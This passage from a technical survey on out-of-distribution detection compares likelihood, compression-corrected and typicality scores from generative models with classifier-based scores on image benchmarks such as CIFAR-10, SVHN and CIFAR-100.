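They infer that complexity plays a major role, since the images differ only in block size. But averaging also reduces contrast. The standard deviation of the pixel values falls from about 74 levels out of 256 in raw noise to 9 for 8 × 8 blocks and 2 for the largest blocks, so the final images are all close to mid-grey. The variance analysis of Nalisnick and colleagues also predicts a high likelihood for such images. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would have had to keep the contrast constant.

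The second test used real images. No program can compute the length of the shortest possible description of an image, but a lossless compressor gives an upper bound. Serrà and colleagues tried PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF, the newest of the three, which nearly always produced the smallest files. The correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for the models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and format, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for those trained on Fashion-MNIST. These figures pool all the test sets, so the extremes (single colours and noise) probably account for much of the correlation.

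A compressor that has never processed a CIFAR-10 image therefore ranks the simple sets almost exactly as Glow does. The rankings differ for the road signs, which compress better than CIFAR-10 photographs (AUROC 0.356) but receive a lower likelihood from Glow (AUROC 0.609). Their likelihood is lower than their simplicity would suggest, and a detector can use that discrepancy.

### Subtracting the compressed size

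Serrà and colleagues measure the discrepancy by subtraction:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d − L(x)

Here d is the number of pixel values and L(x) is the compressed length in bits divided by d, so both terms are in bits per dimension. A high S indicates an outlier. S is the compressor-based likelihood ratio mentioned earlier, in which a code of n bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ⁿ.

The second column of the following example contains the averages that Nalisnick and colleagues measured for their Glow model. The compressed sizes are invented, but it is true that no lossless format can store random pixels in fewer than 8 bits per value on average.

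| Image | Bits per dimension under Glow | Compressed size | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3.46 | 4.3 | −0.84 |
| House number | 2.39 | 2.7 | −0.31 |
| Uniform grey | 0.59 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| Random pixels | 15.77 | 8.0 | 7.77 |

Glow encodes the photograph in 0.84 fewer bits than the compressor because it was trained on such images. It saves only 0.31 bits on the house number, so S ranks the house number as more suspicious, even though Glow assigns it a higher likelihood. For uniform grey and random pixels, the general-purpose compressor uses fewer bits than Glow. S can therefore flag images that are much simpler or much more complex than the training data.

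Serrà and colleagues propose zero as one possible threshold, where the compressor and the model fit an image equally well. In the example, this threshold would accept the house number. A quantile of the training images' scores is safer because it does not depend on the compressor's absolute quality.

With FLIF as the compressor, S reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the four simplest sets and on noise, for both models. The remaining results were more mixed:

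| Test set | S with Glow | S with PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.950 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10, test split | 0.618 | 0.514 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.736 | 0.535 |
| CelebA | 0.863 | 0.776 |
| FaceScrub | 0.859 | 0.760 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.716 | 0.589 |
| TrafficSign | 0.931 | 0.870 |

The correction removes the reversal on SVHN and greatly improves the detection of road signs. But on CIFAR-100, PixelCNN++'s score only rises from 0.526 to 0.535, and on TinyImageNet it falls from 0.642 to 0.589. Photographs of other objects are about as complex as CIFAR-10 photographs, so there is little complexity bias to correct.

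Glow's higher score on CIFAR-100, 0.736, probably comes partly from the images being new, whatever their classes. Glow also scores 0.618 on new CIFAR-10 images, which a detector should accept. Subtracting the compressed size removes much of the variation between images, which probably makes the small difference between training images and new ones easier to detect. Comparing CIFAR-100 with held-out CIFAR-10 images would probably have given a lower score.

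### The compressor as a hidden setting

Serrà and colleagues call S parameter-free because there is nothing to tune once the model and the compressor are fixed. But the choice of compressor, which already made such a difference on Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST, also matters on other pairs. These are the AUROCs of S with Glow:

| Benchmark pair | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |
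| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |

A developer without any outliers could reasonably choose the format that produces the smallest files, which is nearly always FLIF. This choice gives the best score for MNIST and CelebA, but on TinyImageNet it scores 0.159 below the best format.

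The choice of compressor also seems to have distorted another of the paper's findings. Serrà and colleagues report that larger Glow models detect outliers better, with AUROCs on SVHN of 0.765, 0.783 and 0.950 for three sizes. These results are labelled PNG, but their comparison of compressors for the largest model gives 0.787 with PNG and 0.950 with FLIF. If the two smaller models did use PNG, the AUROCs with PNG throughout are 0.765, 0.783 and 0.787, and most of the apparent gain comes from the change of compressor. The figures for the other test sets are consistent with this explanation.

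In *Shaken, and Stirred*, Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues (2022) used a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 to confirm the link between likelihood and compressed size for natural images, but found that it does not hold for artificial ones. Single-colour images all compressed to nearly the same length, while their log-likelihoods ranged from about −20,000 to 0 depending on the colour. This spread may be why single colours are misranked slightly less badly than MNIST in Serrà and colleagues' results, despite having the highest average likelihood.

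Images with repeating colour patterns behaved in the opposite way. Their log-likelihoods hardly differed, but their PNG lengths ranged from about 250 to 25,000 bits. An uncompressed image takes up 24,576 bits, so PNG did not exploit the pattern in the longest files. S therefore differs by about 8 bits per dimension between the images with the shortest and longest files, although the model assigns them almost the same likelihood. In the example, the photograph and the house number differed by only about half a bit. A regular pattern that the model predicts well and PNG compresses badly would get a very low S, and the detector would accept it. Umapathi and colleagues found similar mismatches with JPEG and FLIF.

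### The typical set

Another response to the reversal is to flag images with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood. The reasoning comes from the typical set, which Choi and colleagues also considered. For a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image, this set is a thin shell far from the origin. The negative log-density at a point x is

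−log p(x) = ½ ‖x‖² + (d/2) log 2π

which is lowest at the origin. But ‖x‖² is a sum of 3,072 squared standard normal values, each averaging 1, so for a random draw it is close to 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. The origin's negative log-density is 1,536 nats below the average, which is 39 standard deviations.

Samples rarely fall near the centre because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷², and the higher density near the centre cannot make up for that. If the origin represents a uniformly grey image, that image has the highest density under this distribution, but samples will almost never look grey.

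Formally, the typical set contains the points whose negative log-density is close to the average, which is the entropy H:

| −log p(x) − H | ≤ ε

For the Gaussian, this becomes ½ · | ‖x‖² − d | ≤ ε. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) suggests that something similar happens with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. SVHN's house numbers would lie in a region of high density but tiny total probability, which would explain why a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives them high likelihood but never generates them.

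The simplest test based on this idea scores an image by how far its log-likelihood is from the training average, in either direction. In Serrà and colleagues' comparison, this two-sided score reached 0.998 on MNIST and 0.845 on SVHN with Glow, compared with 0.001 and 0.083 for plain likelihood. Reversing the likelihood rule would have given 0.917 on SVHN, so the two-sided score does somewhat worse there, but it doesn't require knowing the direction beforehand.

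On CelebA, the typicality score had an AUROC of 0.458, worse than guessing and worse than the 0.621 of plain likelihood. An AUROC below 0.5 means the faces' log-likelihoods tend to be closer to the training average than those of the CIFAR-10 images. The score was also weak on CIFAR-100 (0.576) and TinyImageNet (0.585). It can detect outliers only if their likelihood is unusual, whatever the images show.

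### Testing images in batches

Nalisnick's group applied the idea to batches of M images, which make a small shift in average likelihood easier to detect. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the average negative log-likelihood of the training images as an estimate of H.
2. Draw 50 random batches of M images from held-out in-distribution data and record how far each batch's average is from H.
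3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
4. Flag a new batch as out-of-distribution if its distance exceeds the threshold.

The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged when the generative model was Glow. The first row contains false alarms.

| Training data | Test batches | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
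| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |

Most of this improvement comes from averaging. The random variation of an average over M images shrinks with the square root of M, while the shift between two datasets stays the same. Suppose the outliers' log-likelihoods are 1.5 standard deviations above the in-distribution average, with the same spread, and the threshold allows 1% false alarms. The test then catches 14% of single images, 33% of pairs and 98% of batches of ten.

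Larger batches help very little if there is hardly any shift. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers for a CIFAR-10 model, the test flagged only about 20% of batches even at M = 150. For a Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than that of CelebA's own test images, so no threshold could reject CIFAR-10 and accept the CelebA test set. The outcome also depended on the model. At M = 25, the test flagged all notMNIST batches with Glow but only 1% with a PixelCNN.

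These percentages are detection rates at one threshold, not AUROCs. Serrà and colleagues nevertheless list the test's detection rates for batches of two, 0.420 on SVHN and 0.140 on MNIST, as AUROCs in their comparison of methods. AUROCs below 0.5 would mean that the test rated outliers as more typical than CIFAR-10 batches more often than not, but it flagged SVHN batches 42 times as often as CIFAR-10 ones.

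The test also requires all the images in a batch to come from the same source. That is reasonable when a camera has been moved or a hospital has bought a new scanner, but not when a rare outlier appears among ordinary images. One outlier in a batch of ten shifts the average only a tenth as much as ten would.

The results give only limited support to the theory of typical sets. A standard t-test, which compares the average likelihood of the batch with that of the training images, flagged 44% of SVHN batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10, nearly the same rates as the typicality test. The most literal application of the theory, measuring distance from the Gaussian shell inside Glow, flagged only 35% of SVHN batches at M = 25.

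Another doubt is that the result depends on how H is estimated. A model's typical set is defined by the model's own entropy, so the natural way to estimate H is from images the model generates. When Nalisnick's group did this with the Fashion-MNIST Glow, the test flagged no notMNIST batches at M = 25. It flagged 100% when they used training images instead, and so compared each batch with the likelihoods of real data. The generated images had more widely scattered likelihoods, so they evidently differed from real clothing.

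Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) point out in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that reducing each image to a single likelihood also discards information. They use a probabilistic circuit, a generative model that combines simple distributions through sums and products, and compare batches by the likelihoods at many points inside the circuit. They report better detection than the typicality test on tabular data and MNIST.

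### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation and attribute the failures to errors in the fitted models. They first show that for almost any score computed from a single image, there is some outlier distribution on which the score does no better than chance, even if the detector uses the exact in-distribution density.

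Their example takes samples from a two-dimensional Gaussian and moves each one along a circle around the origin until it lies on the diagonal. The moved points form a line instead of a round cloud. But each point keeps its distance from the origin and therefore its density, so likelihood separates the two groups no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). The two-sided score also fails, as does the batch test with any batch size, because both depend only on the likelihoods. Like Zhang and Wischik's argument, this shows that no detector suits every kind of outlier, but it does not explain the results on house numbers, whose likelihoods differ greatly from those of CIFAR-10 images.

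The objection to the typical set itself is that its boundary is arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, typical sequences of 100 tosses contain about 75 heads. The all-heads sequence is not typical, although it is the most probable single sequence, 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those typical sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. If the reason for flagging everything outside the typical set is that the set is small and highly probable, the new set is at least as good, and it accepts the all-heads sequence.

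This shows that size and probability alone do not single out the typical set. A commentary by appliedAI TransferLab similarly notes that, for the Gaussian, a small region around the origin has a higher probability than any region of equal volume in the shell. The origin counts as abnormal only if abnormality is judged by distance from the centre. An engineer might have good reason to care about that distance, or about the proportion of heads, but only based on knowledge of the likely outliers.

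Zhang and colleagues argue that if house numbers have high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, as the typical-set account holds, then they are possible CIFAR-10 images, and no detector could separate the two datasets perfectly. A faulty model could also detect outliers better than a perfect one. To demonstrate this, they treated a published Glow as the true distribution, generated 40,000 images from it, and briefly trained a second Glow on those images. The second model fitted worse than the first, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but detected CelebA better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

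They find it more plausible that the datasets do not overlap, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples. A perfect model would then give house numbers zero probability, so the high likelihoods they receive must be errors in the fitted model.

A small error in a model's probabilities can make likelihood rank outliers above in-distribution images. Suppose the in-distribution data consist of a million equally probable images, and 10,000 other images are outliers that should have zero probability. A model instead spreads 1% of the probability evenly over the outliers and 99% evenly over the in-distribution images. Each outlier then has a probability of 0.000001 and each in-distribution image 0.00000099, so every outlier ranks above every in-distribution image. Yet 99% of the model's samples are still in-distribution, and the average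 negative log-likelihood of the in-distribution images rises by only 0.01 nats, from 13.82 to 13.83. With only 100 outliers, an error of 0.01% would produce the same ranking.

For real images, the necessary error could be far smaller still. The earlier entropy estimate for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN put the mismatch between house numbers and the CIFAR-10 model at about 1,020 bits per image. A model with that mismatch can still give all house numbers together a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰²⁰. Removing that probability would raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images by an amount too small to measure, so maximum-likelihood training provides practically no signal for removing it.

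Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++ to give Fashion-MNIST high likelihood and MNIST low likelihood. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while Fashion-MNIST's average log-likelihood fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. Like Kirichenko and colleagues' flow, the model could represent a density that separates the datasets, but ordinary training did not produce one. The training used the test outliers themselves, so the experiment does not provide a way to detect unknown outliers.

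The argument shows that a tiny error is enough to cause the reversal and that a good generator can be a poor detector. It does not prove that the reversal on real images is an error, because that depends on the datasets not overlapping, which Zhang and colleagues call untestable. No feasible sample of CIFAR-10 photographs could distinguish a true probability of zero from one of 2⁻¹⁰²⁰. The success of two-sided tests does not settle the question either, because these tests flag likelihoods far from the training average, including high ones that the model assigned to outliers by mistake.

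### Density depends on the coordinates

Even a perfect density would not determine which inputs are out-of-distribution if, as Le Lan and Dinh argue, density depends on how the data are encoded. A change of coordinates can reverse a detector's decisions. Suppose 95% of an instrument's readings are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, where the density is 1.9, and the other 5% are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, where it is 0.1. A rule that flags low-density readings would flag the upper half of the range.

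We can relabel the instrument's scale by leaving the lower half unchanged and shrinking every distance in the upper half to a hundredth of its length, so that a reading of 0.7 becomes 0.502. Each new reading still corresponds to exactly one old reading. But the 5% of readings from the upper half now occupy a hundredth of the space, so their density is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The density in the lower half is still 1.9, so the same rule now flags readings from the lower half first.

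The probability of the upper half stayed at 5%, but its density, the probability per unit of length, changed because the unit changed. Le Lan and Dinh prove that rescaling a single coordinate in this way can give the points almost any chosen ranking by density, in any number of dimensions. Requiring the data to follow a fixed distribution, such as the Gaussian inside Glow, does not prevent this. In two or more dimensions, an invertible map can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution.

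They also constructed a case with ordinary pixel colours. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and nearly all the others are black or almost black. The white pixels stand out to a person, but the dark pixels are spread over a range of colours with a thousand times the volume of the white pixels' range, so the two groups have the same density. The density rule instead flags one shade of dark grey that looks almost the same as the other dark pixels.

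Le Lan and Dinh derive from such cases the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, an anomaly detector should give the same result under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. Reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle. The appliedAI TransferLab commentary agrees with the reviewers and explains why with a story about physicists.

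The physicists know that the states of a particle are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except in one short interval where the density is half as high, and they want to find that interval. Their equipment cannot measure a state directly and records only the share of other particles with a lower state. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 wherever the interval is, so even unlimited data would not reveal it. A method that learns from normal data alone cannot work equally well in all coordinates, because it would have to work in these too. The commentary therefore treats the choice of coordinates as an assumption that a detector needs and should state, along with the assumption that anomalies are rare, spread out and mostly separate from the normal data.

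Even without the principle, it remains mathematically true that, for continuous data, low density is not a meaningful sign of novelty until someone has justified the coordinates. But this does not show that pixel coordinates caused the reversal on SVHN. PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities rather than densities to discrete images, and relabelling those images one for one would not change the probabilities. Yet it shows the same reversal as Glow, and both have an AUROC of 0.083. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not carry over directly to discrete data. They argue that discrete data still involves arbitrary choices, such as how finely to divide the colours, because these choices determine which inputs count as the same.

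Zhang and colleagues instead point out that an image with zero density has zero density in any coordinates, so if the datasets do not overlap, no change of coordinates can give a house number a higher density than a CIFAR-10 photograph. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that premise, because adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset gives every possible image some density, and the models in use spread their probability over the whole space anyway. Both proofs are sound under their own assumptions, but the two groups disagree about whether the true density of CIFAR-10 at a house number is zero or just very small.

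A density ratio avoids the coordinate problem. In the relabelled instrument, the densities of the normal data and of a reference distribution would both rise a hundredfold in the upper half, and the factor would cancel. Le Lan and Dinh recommend ratios for this reason, and also because the developer must then state how the anomalies might be distributed. But the factor cancels only if the reference changes along with the data. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same fixed order would lose no information, but the PNG files would grow, because PNG compression relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. S would keep its value only if the pixels were put back in their original order before compression.

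## CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100: similar images, different classes

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so their photographs have the same size and much the same style. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in their smooth colour, and handwritten digits differ in their black background, but a CIFAR-100 picture of an apple or a bottle has no such distinguishing feature. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an enlarged version of the OpenOOD benchmark, classes the pair as near-OOD for this reason. To flag the apple, a detector has to respond to the fact that it belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck).

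Likelihood separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.526 for Serrà and colleagues' PixelCNN++, though it does not rank the two sets in the wrong order. Their images are about equally complex, and little else in the likelihood distinguishes them.

The MSP does much better, with an AUROC of 0.872. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park et al., 2026) lists this figure as the baseline for its own method. The figure comes from an earlier benchmark, and the averages match those of Zhang and colleagues, who in 2023 trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network, three times on CIFAR-10 and reached 95.1% accuracy.

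Class labels are the most likely reason for the gap. Ten equally common classes carry log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of information, so even a perfect generative model could save at most 3.3 bits per image on average by knowing the class. PixelCNN++ needs 8,970 bits for a CIFAR-10 image, so knowing the class would save less than 0.04% of the total. Predicting fur or sky slightly better would save far more. A classifier's loss depends only on those 3.3 bits. To lower it, the network has to learn features that separate cats from dogs and ships from trucks, such as ears, hulls and wheels. Apples, one of the CIFAR-100 classes, have none of these features.

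### Removing the overlapping classes

In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) wanted a test in which the outliers differ from the training images in little besides meaning. They trained on CIFAR-10 and took the outliers from CIFAR-100, after removing every class that overlaps with CIFAR-10 in a broad sense: all vehicles and all creatures except insects. That left 45 of the 100 classes, including flowers, furniture, fruit, trees and landscapes.

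They compared likelihood, two-sided likelihood and the compression-corrected score with a method of their own, the white noise test. It examines a model's prediction errors instead of its likelihood. The model predicts each pixel value from the preceding ones, and the test takes the differences between the actual and predicted values. On familiar images these errors should be uncorrelated, like white noise. On unfamiliar images the model leaves some structure unexplained, so errors in nearby pixels tend to rise and fall together. The test adds up the squared correlations:

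Q = d · Σ ρ_l²

Here d is the number of pixel values and ρ_l is the correlation between errors l positions apart. The sum includes only distances of whole image rows, so it compares each error with those directly above it. With pure noise, each term averages about 1. A correlation of 0.1 adds 3,072 × 0.01, or 30.7, so even weak structure raises Q noticeably.

The table gives the AUROCs on the reduced CIFAR-100. The linear Gaussian model predicts each pixel value as a weighted sum of the values before it. For the VAEs, which have latent codes of 64 and 512 dimensions, the white noise test applies the same kind of linear model to the reconstruction errors.

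| Model | Likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | Compression-corrected | White noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Linear Gaussian | 0.56 | 0.59 | – | 0.60 |
| VAE, 64 numbers | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| VAE, 512 numbers | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have few low-level differences. The linear Gaussian model's white noise test scored 0.95 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN but only 0.60 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. Ren and colleagues' background ratio cannot help much because it cancels the background, and the backgrounds in these two datasets are alike. When Wang and colleagues ran it on both outlier sets, its scores fell even lower, from 0.96 on SVHN to 0.40 on the reduced CIFAR-100 with a VAE, and from 0.79 to 0.45 with a small PixelCNN++.

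The exception is the white noise test on VAE errors, which scores 0.84 and 0.80. Wang and colleagues conclude that VAEs can distinguish sets with very different meanings even when they assign both similar likelihoods. That may be right, but the score only measures correlations between vertically aligned errors. The layout of a landscape or a flower could produce such correlations even if the VAE has learned nothing about objects. The 0.84 is also not comparable with the MSP's 0.872, because removing the animals and vehicles took out the outliers that look most like CIFAR-10.

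### Blended classes from BigGAN

For a stricter control, Wang and colleagues generated images with BigGAN, a network that produces pictures of a requested ImageNet class. They chose three pairs of classes with similar backgrounds, such as elephant and magpie. For each pair, the in-distribution images were blends, which BigGAN produces when it receives both classes at half strength, and the outliers were pictures of one class or the other. They generated 200,000 images for each test and shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels. The next table gives the AUROC of plain likelihood.

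| Model | Reduced CIFAR-100 | Sea snake and electric ray | Bus and vending machine | Elephant and magpie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Linear Gaussian | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| VAE, 64 numbers | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| VAE, 512 numbers | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Every model did better on all three synthetic tests than on the CIFAR photographs, although the change in meaning is smaller in the synthetic tests. This counts against the view that density models learn nothing about what an image shows. If that view were right and the synthetic sets differed in little besides meaning, the scores should have stayed near 0.5.

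But image complexity explains part of the gain. In the bus and vending machine test, the outliers were slightly more complex than the blends. Because the models tend to assign higher likelihood to simpler images, they ranked the outliers below the blends, which is the correct order. Correcting for compressed size removed this advantage and lowered the AUROC of PixelCNN++ from 0.61 to 0.48. The linear Gaussian model, which cannot represent objects, also scored at least 0.60 on all three tests.

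In the elephant and magpie test, the correction raised the smaller VAE's score from 0.85 to 0.93, so a bias towards simple images cannot account for the result. The VAE's narrow code may have forced it to learn overall shapes, but it may also have picked up traces left by blending the images. PixelCNN++ scored only 0.57 on the same images, or 0.56 with the correction. The VAE's result shows that some density models can detect a subtle change of content under some conditions, but not that they understand it.

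### Shared features and high confidence

At a threshold that catches 95% of the CIFAR-100 photographs, the MSP also flags 53.1% of the CIFAR-10 ones. This is the FPR95 as Zhang and colleagues define it, with outliers as the positive class, so it counts false alarms rather than accepted outliers. The most confident 5% of the CIFAR-100 photographs therefore get a higher MSP than more than half of the CIFAR-10 ones. An obvious cause is that known and unknown classes share features. A wolf has the ears, fur and muzzle by which a CIFAR-10 classifier recognizes dogs, and nothing in training required the classifier to tell the two apart. Suppose a photograph of a wolf gets a logit of 9 for dog, 5 for cat and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Its MSP is 0.98, whereas a photograph of an apple with a top logit of 2 and nine others of 0.5 gets 0.33.

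Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, measured how shared features affect detection when all the classes are variants of one kind of thing. They trained a network on 100 species of bird and ranked 100 other species by how many attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour, each shared with its most similar training species. With the maximum logit as the score, the AUROC was 0.883 for the least similar species and 0.793 for the rest. For types of aircraft, the figures were 0.907 and 0.823. The number of unknown classes mattered much less. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 in a test on ImageNet lowered the AUROC by about 0.006.

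The usual repairs to the MSP make it worse on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. These are some of the results that Park and colleagues list:

| Score | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of outliers |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.872 | 53.1% |
| Maximum logit | 0.863 | 66.6% |
| ODIN | 0.822 | 77.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.897 | 37.6% |
| Park and colleagues' method | 0.895 | 44.1% |

The nearest-neighbour score measures how far an image's features lie from those of the closest training images. Park and colleagues' method measures how sharply a loss function curves around the features. Both use information beyond the logits but gain only two or three points of AUROC. However, the nearest-neighbour score raises far fewer false alarms than the MSP when each catches 95% of the outliers.

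Swapping the datasets makes the task harder. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, the MSP scores 0.785 and Park and colleagues' method scores slightly less, 0.781. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows the same pattern. It tests a variant of the MSP based on class centroids, which improves on the MSP in all its CIFAR tests except when CIFAR-10 is the outlier set for CIFAR-100.

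However, a classifier sometimes detects out-of-distribution images more easily when their style is similar to that of its training images. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, Zhang and colleagues' MSP averaged 0.803 on the near-OOD sets and 0.778 on the far-OOD sets, which include digits and textures. Vaze and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network also detected CIFAR-10 photographs better than Gaussian noise (0.777 against 0.735). The MSP depends on evidence for the known classes, and an image in an unfamiliar style can contain such evidence by chance.

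### More accurate classifiers detect more

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers more accurate on their own classes also tend to be better at detecting images from other classes. They trained small convolutional networks on some of the classes in a dataset and used the remaining classes as outliers. Across several datasets and three training methods, accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with the AUROC for detecting unknown ones. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.97, but that figure comes from only four networks.

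A correlation across datasets could mean only that some datasets are easier for both classification and detection, so improving the classifier on a fixed task gives more convincing evidence. With 20 known classes from TinyImageNet, longer training, stronger data augmentation and similar measures raised the accuracy from 64.3% to 84.2% and the AUROC of the maximum logit from 0.696 to 0.830. On CIFAR-10, with six classes known and four unknown, better training raised the AUROC of the MSP from a published 0.677 to 0.901 without changing how the score is computed. Earlier papers that reported large gains over the MSP had therefore often compared their methods with a poorly trained classifier.

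Vaze and colleagues explain the link by the length of the feature vector, the ‖z‖ in Pearce and colleagues' formula. Training lowers the loss by lengthening the vectors of images that the network classifies correctly. A long vector risks a large penalty when the classification is doubtful, so the vectors of doubtful images stay shorter. The same tends to happen with images of unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues tracked the average vector lengths during training on the six-class CIFAR-10 task. The lengths for known and unknown classes started out almost equal, but those for known classes then grew much more.

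For this reason, they preferred the maximum logit, which keeps the length that the softmax partly removes. It scored 0.936 on the six-class task, against 0.901 for the MSP. In the OpenOOD results on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, however, the MSP scores higher. The two experiments use different networks, training and outliers, so their results do not show which score is better for near-OOD images in general.

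The link with accuracy is also weaker across different kinds of network. Among different kinds of classifier trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 when they were distant. Among residual networks alone, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

### Pretrained networks

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took large networks that others had trained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled image dataset with thousands of object categories, and trained them further on CIFAR. The Vision Transformer (ViT) processes an image as a sequence of patches, BiT is a residual network, and MLP-Mixer uses neither convolutions nor attention. The table's AUROCs are all for CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100.

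| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT (R50x1) | 97.5% | 0.859 | 0.955 |
| MLP-Mixer | 97.6% | 0.963 | 0.979 |
| ViT | 98.1% | 0.977 | 0.984 |

With the ViT, MSP reached 0.977, about ten points above the ResNet-18 figure, although the networks differ in size and training as well as in pretraining. On the harder CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 task, the ViT scored 0.919 with MSP and 0.955 with the Mahalanobis distance. A ViT with a residual network in front scored 0.962 with the Mahalanobis distance. The previous best on this task was about 0.85, from a hybrid that fits a density model to a classifier's features.

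Accuracy cannot explain these differences. BiT and MLP-Mixer classify CIFAR-10 almost equally well, but their MSPs are ten points apart. BiT's MSP is also worse than that of the ResNet-18, which is less accurate and has no pretraining. BiT's Mahalanobis distance is much better than its MSP, so its features contain information about novelty that the softmax output loses.

Pretraining with labels also seems to help detection. Fort and colleagues compared a ViT pretrained without labels with one pretrained with them, and stopped the second early so that both had about 89% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Against CIFAR-10, the MSP scored 0.813 without labels and 0.888 with them. Other differences between the two training procedures may explain some of the gap.

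ImageNet-21k covers many kinds of object, so a network pretrained on it has probably already learned to recognize some of the supposedly unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues raise this problem for their own ImageNet test, where a ViT detected unknown classes better than expected from its accuracy, but had seen those classes in pretraining. Developers who expect everyday objects as outliers can still benefit, since they can download the same networks. The scores are weaker evidence of how well the networks detect objects that are also absent from the pretraining data.

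CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, needs no training on CIFAR. It compares an image with the names of the classes. Given only the ten CIFAR-10 names, it reached 0.892 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. Adding the CIFAR-100 names raised this to 0.947, but that requires knowing the outlier classes in advance. Training on auxiliary outliers gives a detector less specific information about the outliers it will face. *AOE* (2026) reports that this training averaged 0.956 on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, against 0.880 for the MSP.

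### Pickup trucks and a perfect score

No class name appears in both datasets, but the boundaries between classes are partly a matter of convention. CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, and CIFAR-10 has one for trucks. A detector that accepts a pickup as a truck makes an error in this test, although many people would call a pickup a truck. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats. A poodle belongs to a new class if the classes stand for breeds, but not if they stand for dogs and cats, and which is meant cannot be determined from the two training classes.

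Ambiguous classes limit the score that a sensible detector should get. Suppose a detector separates 99 of the CIFAR-100 classes perfectly from CIFAR-10 but scores pickup trucks like ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.995. If ten classes were equally ambiguous, it would be 0.95. To score perfectly, a detector would have to follow the dataset makers' class definitions exactly or exploit some remaining difference between the two sets of photographs.

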